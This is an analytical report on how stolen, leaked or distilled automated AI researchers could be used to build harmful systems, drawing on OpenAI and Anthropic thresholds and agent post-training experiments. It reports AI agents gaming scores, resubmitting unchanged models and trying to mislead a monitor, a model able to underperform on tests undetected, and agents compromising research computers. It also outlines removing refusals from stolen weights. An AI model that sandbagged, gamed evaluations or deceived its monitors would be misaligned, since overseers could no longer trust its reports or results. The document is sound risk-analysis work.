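# Theft, leakage and imitation of automated AI researchers as a route to misuse

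## How a stolen AI researcher could lead to misuse

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can do most or all of the work of human AI researchers, including designing experiments, writing and running the code, and using the results to build better AI systems. Several companies are trying to make one. If someone stole such a system, obtained it through a leak or copied it closely enough, they could use it to build other AI systems that do harm and that its developer would never have accepted, such as a model that specialises in breaking into hospital networks.

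Other people's reactions to a theft can also be dangerous. A careful developer that learns of a theft, or only suspects one, may cut short its safety tests to stay ahead of the thief, and a government may rush into a bad law or a confrontation. Nobody has publicly documented a case in which all of this happened.

### The parts of an automated researcher

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) divides AI research between two kinds of job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep runs from crashing, fix bugs and collect data. AI systems have so far taken over more of the engineering than of the science. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction,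 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants a full automated researcher by March 2028, but its staff still set the research priorities.

Four things go into such a system, and a thief may get some of them without the others.

A trained model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. RAND, an American research organisation, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work because they are the product of what the company spent on data, algorithms and computing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that an adversary who steals the weights gets the model's abilities without having to do the research behind them.

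Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models or training them more cheaply, and most of them are not contained in a model's weights. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post by Banerjee on attackers' motives, argues that weights reveal little beyond a model's architecture unless the developer trained the model on internal documents, which a thief could then ask it about. A commenter doubted that even this would work, because current models cannot recite how their developers trained them. A thief with only the weights would therefore have a working AI researcher but not know how to train its successor, and would have to use the stolen system to rediscover the methods.

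Scaffolding is the software around the model that gives it tools, stores its notes, and splits long projects among many copies. A competent team could probably write its own with the stolen model's help, so a lack of scaffolding would be more likely to delay a thief than to stop one.

Compute, the chips and computing time needed to train and run models, is the one part that nobody can copy. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of tests, models wrote about 5 × 10^5 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million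 if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more compute to run than today's models do.

A thief would be short of compute. By the same division, a stolen system running on a thousandth of OpenAI's compute would amount to about 20,000 researchers using the central estimate, and fewer in practice because their experiments also need chips. That is still more than the thousands of researchers a leading AI company employs.

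### Direct and indirect misuse

In direct misuse, someone asks a model for harmful help, such as how to grow a pathogen or break into a particular company's network. In indirect misuse, the user only asks the model to build another system, and that system gives the harmful help.

For example, a group might want a tool for breaking into industrial control systems. It could ask its automated researcher to collect the relevant code, set up a simulated network in which a model earns a reward each time it gains access, train a freely available model there, and repeat the training with whichever settings worked best. The reward reveals the purpose, but nearly all the other work is ordinary machine-learning engineering. The finished tool would never refuse a request, because nobody trained it to do so.

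*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, counts three kinds of model as "catastrophically dangerous": those that can cause large-scale harm directly, those that can automate enough AI research to lead to such a model, and those that someone could modify into either. It adds that the danger of automating research may be "less apparent", which makes building such models more tempting. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives a similar list of six abilities that should each trigger costly precautions. Five concern weapons, hacking and mass persuasion, and the other is the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically.

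There is some small-scale evidence that a safeguarded model's answers can be used to give other models harmful abilities. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, cites an experiment in which Kaunismaa and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) open models on chemistry answers from a safeguarded frontier model. The open models gained dangerous chemistry abilities. Human researchers did this work, so the experiment does not show whether an automated researcher could get around safeguards this way on its own.

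### What is left of the safeguards

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is trained into its weights, and a new holder of those weights can train it out. People routinely do this with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that users have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards.

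The other protections are part of the service through which a developer sells access, so they don't apply when a thief runs the model on different machines. They include filters that screen questions and answers, logs that reveal suspicious patterns, and staff who close accounts. Better refusals would not help much either. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) warns that poor security for the weights could undo even "jailbreak-proof" measures. The developer also cannot get the weights back. Even if a thief agreed to delete them, the developer might be unable to confirm it, since *The Closing Window* describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem.

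Some protection might survive a theft. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists models that run only on particular hardware and models that resist fine-tuning. A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that a thief who removes the refusals gets a model with little dangerous knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, rates this kind of filtering as useful, but notes that efforts to make models resist tampering have had trouble holding up. Filtering would protect less well against the theft of an automated researcher than of a chatbot, because the thief could ask the researcher to gather data on the missing subjects and train a successor on it.

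### Theft, leakage and imitation

Theft here means copying a system from its developer's computers without authorisation. Leakage means exposure through carelessness or by someone with legitimate access. Imitation means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them, a technique known as distillation, which requires no break-in. The new holder typically ends up with something quite different in each case.

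| Route | What the new holder has | What the new holder still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The full weights, perhaps with some secrets | Compute, and often the method for training a successor |
| Leakage | Part of the recipe, such as code, training methods or scaffolding | The trained model itself, and the compute to train one |
| Imitation | An approximate copy | Whatever abilities did not carry over |

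Real cases can fit more than one row. For example, an employee can leak complete weights, and Banerjee says that anyone able to steal weights has probably stolen many of the algorithmic secrets too.

How much a thief gains also depends on what was available for free. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, and Chan and colleagues cite an estimate of four months. On those figures, a stolen copy of a public model saves its holder a few months. Banerjee sees much more value in a model that the developer uses internally and has not released. If such a model made research five times faster (a made-up figure), a country that was behind could use it to jump ahead. Toner and colleagues expect heavy automation to widen the gap between the models inside companies and everything available outside, so a stolen internal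 model would be worth more as automation succeeds. However, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) judges an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

### States and smaller groups

A state can pay for a long operation against a well-guarded company, and it may already own large data centres. It would most likely use the stolen system in its own AI programme to catch up, and it would have reason to keep the theft secret, since exposure would harm its diplomatic relations. A criminal gang or terrorist group has less money and fewer chips, but building a narrow attack tool presumably takes far less of both than building a rival to the leading models. Activist hackers might publish the weights, though Banerjee thinks such weakly equipped attackers are very unlikely to steal them unless AI itself gives attackers a large advantage in computer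 security.

The harm that a given system adds also depends on who has it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares each actor's capabilities to a ladder with missing rungs, some of which AI can supply. A state weapons programme may already have most of what a specialised system could offer. The same system could help a small group a great deal, but only if the group also has the laboratory and materials, which stolen files would not provide.

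### Five conditions

For the whole threat to come true, five things have to happen:

1. A capable research system exists.
2. Someone other than its developer gets it, or a close copy.
3. They can run it, which takes chips, electricity and skilled people.
4. They build something harmful with it.
5. Others learn of this and hurry.

Each piece of evidence is relevant to one or more of these conditions. For example, a company's measurements of its own research help show whether a capable system exists, and a theft by an employee helps show whether outsiders can get hold of it.

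Unlike the other risks, rushed decisions require only that people believe a theft has happened. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made losing a safety margin through theft one of his central worries. Chan and colleagues describe a similar problem between states, in which rivals might be tempted to act pre-emptively if they expect one country to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. The Institute for Progress (IFP) worries that if serious risks from automated research begin to show, domestic public pressure could produce badly designed laws, such as a ban on AI data centres.

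Several steps can each be plausible and still be fairly unlikely to all happen, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that over some period the chances are 0.8 that a capable system exists, 0.4 that someone else gets it, 0.5 that they can run it, 0.3 that they build something harmful and 0.5 that others then hurry. Multiplying the first four gives 0.048, so a harmful system appears in about 5% of cases. It appears and others then hurry in 2.4% of cases.

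The multiplication is only right if each figure already takes the earlier conditions as given. People who estimate each step separately, by asking what an average thief could do, can go badly wrong. Imagine that the would-be thief is equally likely to be a capable state or a small group, with these chances, which are also invented:

| | Capable state | Small group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the system | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
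| Can run it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Builds something harmful | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The averages match the numbers above, but the state's chances multiply to 0.063 and the group's to 0.005, for an average of 0.034. With the 0.8 chance that a capable system exists, the result is 2.7% instead of 4.8%. It is lower because the thieves who are able to steal and run the system are mostly not the ones who want to do harm with it. If both are equally inclined to harm, at 0.3, the averages stay the same but the result rises to 7.7%, because a thief who can break into a guarded data centre can usually also run the system inside.

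### What the experts disagree about

The 0.8 in that sum depends on how far and how fast AI research will be automated, which is disputed. Early work on the subject looked mostly at what could go wrong inside the developer. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan, Cundy and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks into two related types, those from automating the research process and those from a rapid growth in abilities. It defines two thresholds and recommends safeguards that developers should have ready before reaching them. Toner and colleagues draw on that paper and describe the same two worries as a loss of human understanding and control, and a loss of time to react.

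The report came out of a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University ran in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants affirmed both worries, loss of time and loss of control. Misuse falls under the first, because rapid progress could put cyberattacks or bioweapons within reach of bad actors before anyone has prepared. Theft would also add to the loss of control. Lermen calculates that 10,000 automated researchers could write about 10^12 tokens a day, while a thousand people reading full time get through roughly 10^8 words. A careful developer has to find some way to check that output or slow it down, whereas a thief can leave it unread.

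The workshop's participants agreed that a runaway acceleration was possible but disagreed about how likely it was, and the report describes four scenarios. In an "explosion", AI does a growing share of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and people drop out of the process. In a "fizzle", AI also does a growing share, but the results are too small to keep the loop going and progress levels off early. Under "Amdahl's law", a rule from computer science about bottlenecks, AI speeds up the coding and the experiments, but overall progress is limited by the jobs it cannot do, such as devising new research programmes. In the "expanding pie", progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

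How much a thief could do with a stolen AI researcher depends on which of the four scenarios occurs. In an intelligence explosion, the thief would lack almost nothing but chips. If bottlenecks or new tasks for humans persist, the thief would also need good human researchers, whom a state can hire but a small group mostly cannot. If progress fizzles, open-weight models would have time to catch up, and there would be much less reason to steal.

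Toner and colleagues doubt that data will settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. Later estimates lean towards acceleration. Chan and colleagues use a quantity *r*, which compares the growth of automated research labour with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if *r* is below 1. The central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appeared. In two of these areas, however, the plausible range extends below 1. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most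 severe and urgent AI risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading companies.

Workshop participants also disagreed about whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields, a disagreement that may matter more for misuse. Some found it self-evident that a system good enough to automate AI research would be good at most things. Others expected each new field to require costly data and adaptation. The answer depends partly on sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task, and partly on how much a field requires trial and error in the physical world, where each experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next.

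A hacking tool can be trained continuously on simulated networks, whereas a system for designing weapons has to wait for laboratory results. Chan and colleagues likewise expect biology to rely on slower, noisier and costlier feedback than AI research does. Toner and colleagues note that a lag between automated research and its effects elsewhere could give governments time to respond. That lag could be very short when the target is software.

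## OpenAI's and Anthropic's measurements of automated research

The companies trying to build automated AI researchers are best placed to know whether there is one worth stealing. OpenAI and Anthropic have each defined how much AI research a model must be able to do before the company's own safety rules require more of it. In November 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it sells to the public, had reached the lower of its two levels, which is roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a good engineering assistant. It did not place the model at the upper level, which is full automation.

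### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risks. One threshold covers systems that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. These fields include energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, which probably suits current systems best and is easier to assess than the other fields. Faster AI research could also soon lead to the dangers in those other fields.

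Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Substitution: its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five.
- Acceleration: it observes or expects AI abilities overall to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend could lead to still faster progress.

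A doubling that came from hiring, extra chips or general gains in productivity would not count.

The allowance for cost affects who could run a stolen system at full scale. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who cost it $500,000 a year each (invented figures). A system that replaced them at five times the cost would require $2.5 billion a year. A large state could pay that, but a criminal gang could afford to run only a small part of the system.

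Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a developer in a normal year might train with 3 times as much compute and make its algorithms 3 times as efficient. This is a 9-fold gain in "effective" scale, so the new model is about as good as one trained by the old methods on 9 times the compute. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain.

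If the supply of chips does not speed up as well, research on algorithms would have to go three times as fast to double the overall rate. If compute still grows 3-fold in the year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient to reach the required 81-fold gain (3 × 27), and a 27-fold improvement normally takes three years (3 × 3 × 3).

A company whose researchers all become twice as productive could still be well short of Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic points out that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its rate of progress. One reason is that ideas need testing, and twice as many ideas have to share the same chips. If, for example, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour, doubling productivity makes that progress about 1.4 times as fast. Algorithms would then become 4.7 times as efficient in a year, up from 3 times. With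 the 3-fold growth in compute, the total gain would be about 14-fold. Reaching 81-fold would require a ninefold rise in productivity.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with the same researchers in 2024.

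OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. A model qualifies if it is an agent that is better at research than human scientists, or if it brings about a generation's improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

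| Threshold | Required effect | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A skilled engineering assistant for every researcher | The same researchers in 2024 |
| Anthropic, substitution | Models can replace the whole research staff at competitive cost | Anthropic's own researchers |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress at twice the rate, plausibly because of automation | Progress without significant AI help |
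| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or progress at five times the rate for several months | Human scientists, or progress in 2024 |

The two companies' baselines have different weaknesses. OpenAI can look up how fast it progressed in 2024, but it has since acquired much more compute, so it would have to work out how much of any speed-up came from the model. Anthropic's comparison in principle excludes the effect of extra compute, but Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, since nobody can observe that. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed its thresholds, and that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

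At the Critical level, OpenAI mostly worries about losing control, because new abilities and risks could appear faster than its staff can find and deal with them. It would halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. At the High level, the only safeguard it lists for self-improvement is stronger security. For models that are High in biology or cybersecurity, it also requires protections against misuse before release. OpenAI would therefore protect a very good research assistant from theft, but would not withhold it from customers because of its research ability alone.

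### The automated research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a deadline of September 2026 for building an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction. By its own measurements, OpenAI met the deadline. In its September account, it supported this claim with figures on how its researchers use AI agents, but it did not publish a pass mark.

At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher by use made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Over a year of 250 working days, these amounts would come to $150,000 and $1.75 million, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, suggests that a few people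 are comfortable running many agents while most use them more sparingly. This uneven use matters for the High threshold, which requires an effect equivalent to giving every researcher an assistant.

OpenAI also added up how long the agents ran. Before June, the total was less than the hours its research staff worked. By mid-August it was 3.1 eight-hour agent-days (about 25 hours) for each day of human labour, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends them finding an important bug, so Kahn goes too far in describing the figure as more than three days of "research output" for every human day.

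The agents also still need help. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. At OpenAI, the people who intervene are experienced researchers with colleagues to ask. If a small group stole the same system, more of its long tasks would probably fail.

OpenAI classified the agents' work using six phases of AI research defined by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, and their help with technical problems and with monitoring training runs grew notably. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the text they produced. This fits the division between engineering and science that Toner and colleagues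 described. However, planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did a lot of it, because choosing between two research directions may take one sentence and carrying out the choice may take thousands of lines of code.

### From below High to High in four months

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that family of three models, rated them all below High for AI self-improvement. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described five tests of research ability.

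The most realistic test uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which experienced researchers had needed hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was higher than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High ability. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early indicator of research ability, because it requires searching through a lot of information but not building new infrastructure. A hidden bug can waste days of computing, so a model that finds bugs quickly saves computing time as well as researchers' time.

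In another test, the model has to write kernels for hardware that OpenAI designed. Kernels are the low-level programs that make calculations run efficiently on a particular chip. GPT-6 Astra did well. The same skill might help a thief whose data centres use less common chips, since the thief would need to adapt the stolen model to run on them.

The remaining tests cover 72 data-science problems and the training of small language models on a single chip. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up a small training run, but OpenAI cautions that this does not demonstrate an ability to design and operate training runs at the scale of its leading models. A thief would need that ability, or people who have it, to build a successor to the stolen model, but not to adapt a small model to a narrow purpose.

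The rating changed with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews these reports, quotes its conclusion in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is High for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, is not. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting this openly, but doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough in a really dangerous case.

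OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first High model it is deploying externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier. Such a model would be more worth stealing. Customers can now use a High model without stealing it, but only through OpenAI's service and with its safeguards in place.

### What a thief could do without more research

A thief who wanted a hacking tool might not have to do any AI research. GPT-6 Astra was already Critical in cybersecurity, meaning that, with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. In one OpenAI test, experts supervised the model for safety but were not allowed to give it any ideas. It found several unknown flaws in a web browser and had a working attack after 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, but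 the model adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

A specialised tool could still offer capabilities beyond GPT-6 Astra's. Irregular, an outside security company, gave the model 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

A specialised system has more left to add in biology. GPT-6 Astra fell short of OpenAI's provisional thresholds on several tests meant to detect Critical ability, including one on predicting how viruses that infect bacteria evolve. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested how well the model could rebuild biological AI models from published papers. A version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69%.

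SecureBio's result is closer to indirect misuse than the general research tests are. A thief who trained the refusals out of a stolen model would have something like the version SecureBio tested, and could ask it to build specialised models in the same way. But reproducing a published paper is easier than designing a new system, because the paper provides the method and a standard to aim for. The result does not show that GPT-6 Astra could design a new system.

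### How much of the speed-up is automation?

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Use of coding agents rose as well, but OpenAI notes that its compute also grew significantly. If a laboratory doubles its chips and its researchers then run twice as many experiments, the agents may have contributed nothing. Better scaffolding can also raise the number of experiments by getting more work out of an unchanged model. Separating these causes matters when judging a theft, because someone who steals a model's weights does not also get the developer's chips or tools.

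Speeding up one part of the work also speeds up the whole project by less than that part. If coding takes four days of a ten-day project and agents make it five times as fast, coding takes 0.8 days and the project takes 6.8, so the project is about 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and says that overall progress will probably not keep pace with its figures on agents. It also says the figures fit the impression of many of its staff that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. That impression is evidence of some effect, but people who feel faster at their own jobs cannot easily tell how much sooner the next model will arrive.

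Usage can even fall because a model has become more capable. On 20 July, after agents had compromised its research computers, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it uses for training. On 7 August, it found early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and restricted the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of the work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. The drop in usage that week would have made Astra look less useful than before.

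A thief could ignore such restrictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident companies are in their monitoring of AI systems, according to Kahn. Pachocki also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. If careful developers slow down because they lack confidence in their monitoring, their measured pace will understate how fast a reckless holder of the same model could progress with the same chips.

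Tests avoid some of these problems because they give different models the same task and resources, but their scores can be too high or too low. A model may score too high by finding a shortcut. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, for example, some versions of the model inferred from a variable's name that there was only one right answer. A model may also score below its ability. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without detection when researchers pushed it to, and Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. These reports contain no evidence that either model held back on the research tests, but a low score is less reassuring than it used to be.

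OpenAI dropped one earlier test of research ability because models had come close to the top score, and another because some of its problems turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions. These changes make it hard to track progress over several years on a single scale.

### Measures that companies could publish

OpenAI wants the law to require companies like itself to track publicly how far they have automated their own research. It published its figures partly to encourage others to do the same and to help the field agree on standards, and it calls its methods preliminary. Besides spending and running time, it reported on these measures:

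| Measure | Result at OpenAI in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers running four or more agents at once | Rising | Agents can duplicate each other's work |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest since counting began | Compute grew too |
| Agents' output by type of research task | All types grew, but planning stayed minimal | Important decisions may take few words |
| Success rate by length of task | Generally rose from January to July | An AI classifier judges success, and only where it can establish the outcome |
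| Successful tasks that needed a person to step in | Over half of those lasting four to eight hours | A small correction counts the same as a crucial idea |
| Requests for technical help from colleagues | Falling in one main channel | Covers only one kind of problem |

The amount of code researchers write is easy to measure, but how it relates to progress is uncertain. OpenAI thinks success rates could be more informative, although they are harder to develop and check. Even OpenAI's count of researchers is imprecise, because it includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

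How often people have to step in is probably the most useful of these measurements for judging what a thief would gain. If agents could finish week-long projects without help, a group with chips but no AI researchers could use a stolen system almost as well as its developer. If agents need a correction every few hours, the group's results would depend heavily on who is available to make it. A company could make the measurement more informative by recording what people did each time they stepped in, since restarting a crashed program takes much less expertise than noticing that an experiment tests the wrong thing.

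## Experiments in which AI agents train other models

Someone who obtained an automated AI researcher would still have to make something harmful with it. Nobody has published a test of that step. Several groups have tested whether AI agents can train other models for harmless purposes, and found that agents are good at narrow tasks with a clear score but much worse at giving a model broad abilities.

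These tests all concern post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions, uses tools or refuses certain requests. Anyone who wanted to build a specialised harmful system would probably use post-training too.

### Ten flaws in small models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents trained bad behaviour out of other developers' models. The experiment covered ten failures, including agreeing with a user's false beliefs, lying under pressure, making claims a source does not support, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, it used an open-weight model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (learned numbers), small enough to train on one chip.

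The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Four of them first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same steps:

1. Read the survey and everyone's results so far, search the web and rank a few possible methods.
2. Write up the best one as a short paper, before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, which looks for forbidden shortcuts.
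4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end AI chip.
5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and post the result for the other agents.

The rules barred the agents from training the small model on a stronger model's answers, so any gain had to come from the method. About three-quarters of the methods used the small model's own answers.

The scoring made it hard to succeed by fixing only part of a problem. Every failure had three to five benchmarks (standard tests), and for each one Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

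share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third would therefore score 0, although the ordinary average is 60%. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

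The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in tests with Petri, an open-source tool that provokes bad behaviour in simulated conversations. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

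These experiments were cheap. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, which at half an hour each takes about 75 hours on a single chip. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, which a small group could afford.

### Agents against 28 researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each of whom had already written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Chen and colleagues then carried out each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%.

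Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, because the agents could keep trying while the human researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its results. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A second attempt might have fixed this.

Picking the best of many noisy scores also makes the agents look better than they are. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the top-scoring method would score about 8 points too high.

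The unequal number of attempts matters less for misuse, because a thief's agents could keep trying too. More important, the agents did not need a human idea to start from. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. On this kind of task, a group without AI researchers could probably get good results from a stolen system.

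That group would still need the work that people contributed. Chen and colleagues chose the failures, checked that the benchmarks measured them properly, and wrote the rules. They watched for cheating and found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor. A thief who did not check for cheating could end up with a model that scores well on the benchmarks but doesn't work.

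In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly stronger model, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had raised the model's score on the Petri audits to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. This was one experiment on the same ten failures, and the unfinished model had already had some alignment training, so the result does not show that Sonnet 5 could build a successor to itself.

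Chen and colleagues first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's later title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which fairly describes the limits. The agents worked only on failures that someone already knew how to measure, and nobody tested whether the repairs would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### Scores on PostTrainBench

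*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a raw model, a target benchmark, one H100 chip and ten hours. The agent had to find its own data, choose a training method and submit a trained model. The experiments used four raw models and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, coding, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing correctly formatted requests to other software).

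In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Google model to code. It collected about 200,000 training examples, but the training was too slow and ran out of time. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing-file error that stopped the trained model from loading, and trained again. The Google model's score rose from 0% to 37.3% in a little over nine hours, and the agent's use of Claude cost $4.62.

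In March 2026, the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The raw models scored 7.5%, and the versions that the models' own makers had post-trained scored 51.1%. Part of the agents' gain was probably just getting the models to answer in the expected form, since raw models reached 18.1% without training when shown a few worked examples.

The scores behind this average varied widely by subject. On function calling, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average score from 1.5% to 75.9%. In two cases, agents' versions of a model outscored the makers' own, for example by 89% to 67% on one Google model. Google had trained its version to do many things, while the agent had trained for only one. On competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 5%, and on graduate-level science it reached 25.5%, about what random guessing would give.

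Scaffolding also made a big difference for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which scored about 20% with OpenAI's own agent software and 7.7% with a general-purpose alternative, barely above the raw models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% with either. Until they wrote suitable software, someone who stole only a model's weights could therefore be missing most of its research ability or almost none, depending on the model.

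### Teaching a small model to train others

Scores have risen since March, and a group with a modest model can now achieve higher scores too. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned published research into 281 practice tasks in training models. They had frontier models attempt the tasks, discarded sessions in which the agent cheated, worked badly or achieved no improvement, and trained two open-weight models on the remaining 324. The larger model more than doubled its score on PostTrainBench.

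| Model doing the training | Score on PostTrainBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, after | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 |

Gao and colleagues ran all these models themselves on a newer version of the benchmark, with a weaker chip, different scaffolding and many useful datasets already downloaded. The scores are therefore not strictly comparable with those from March. The table also leaves out the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which would probably do better.

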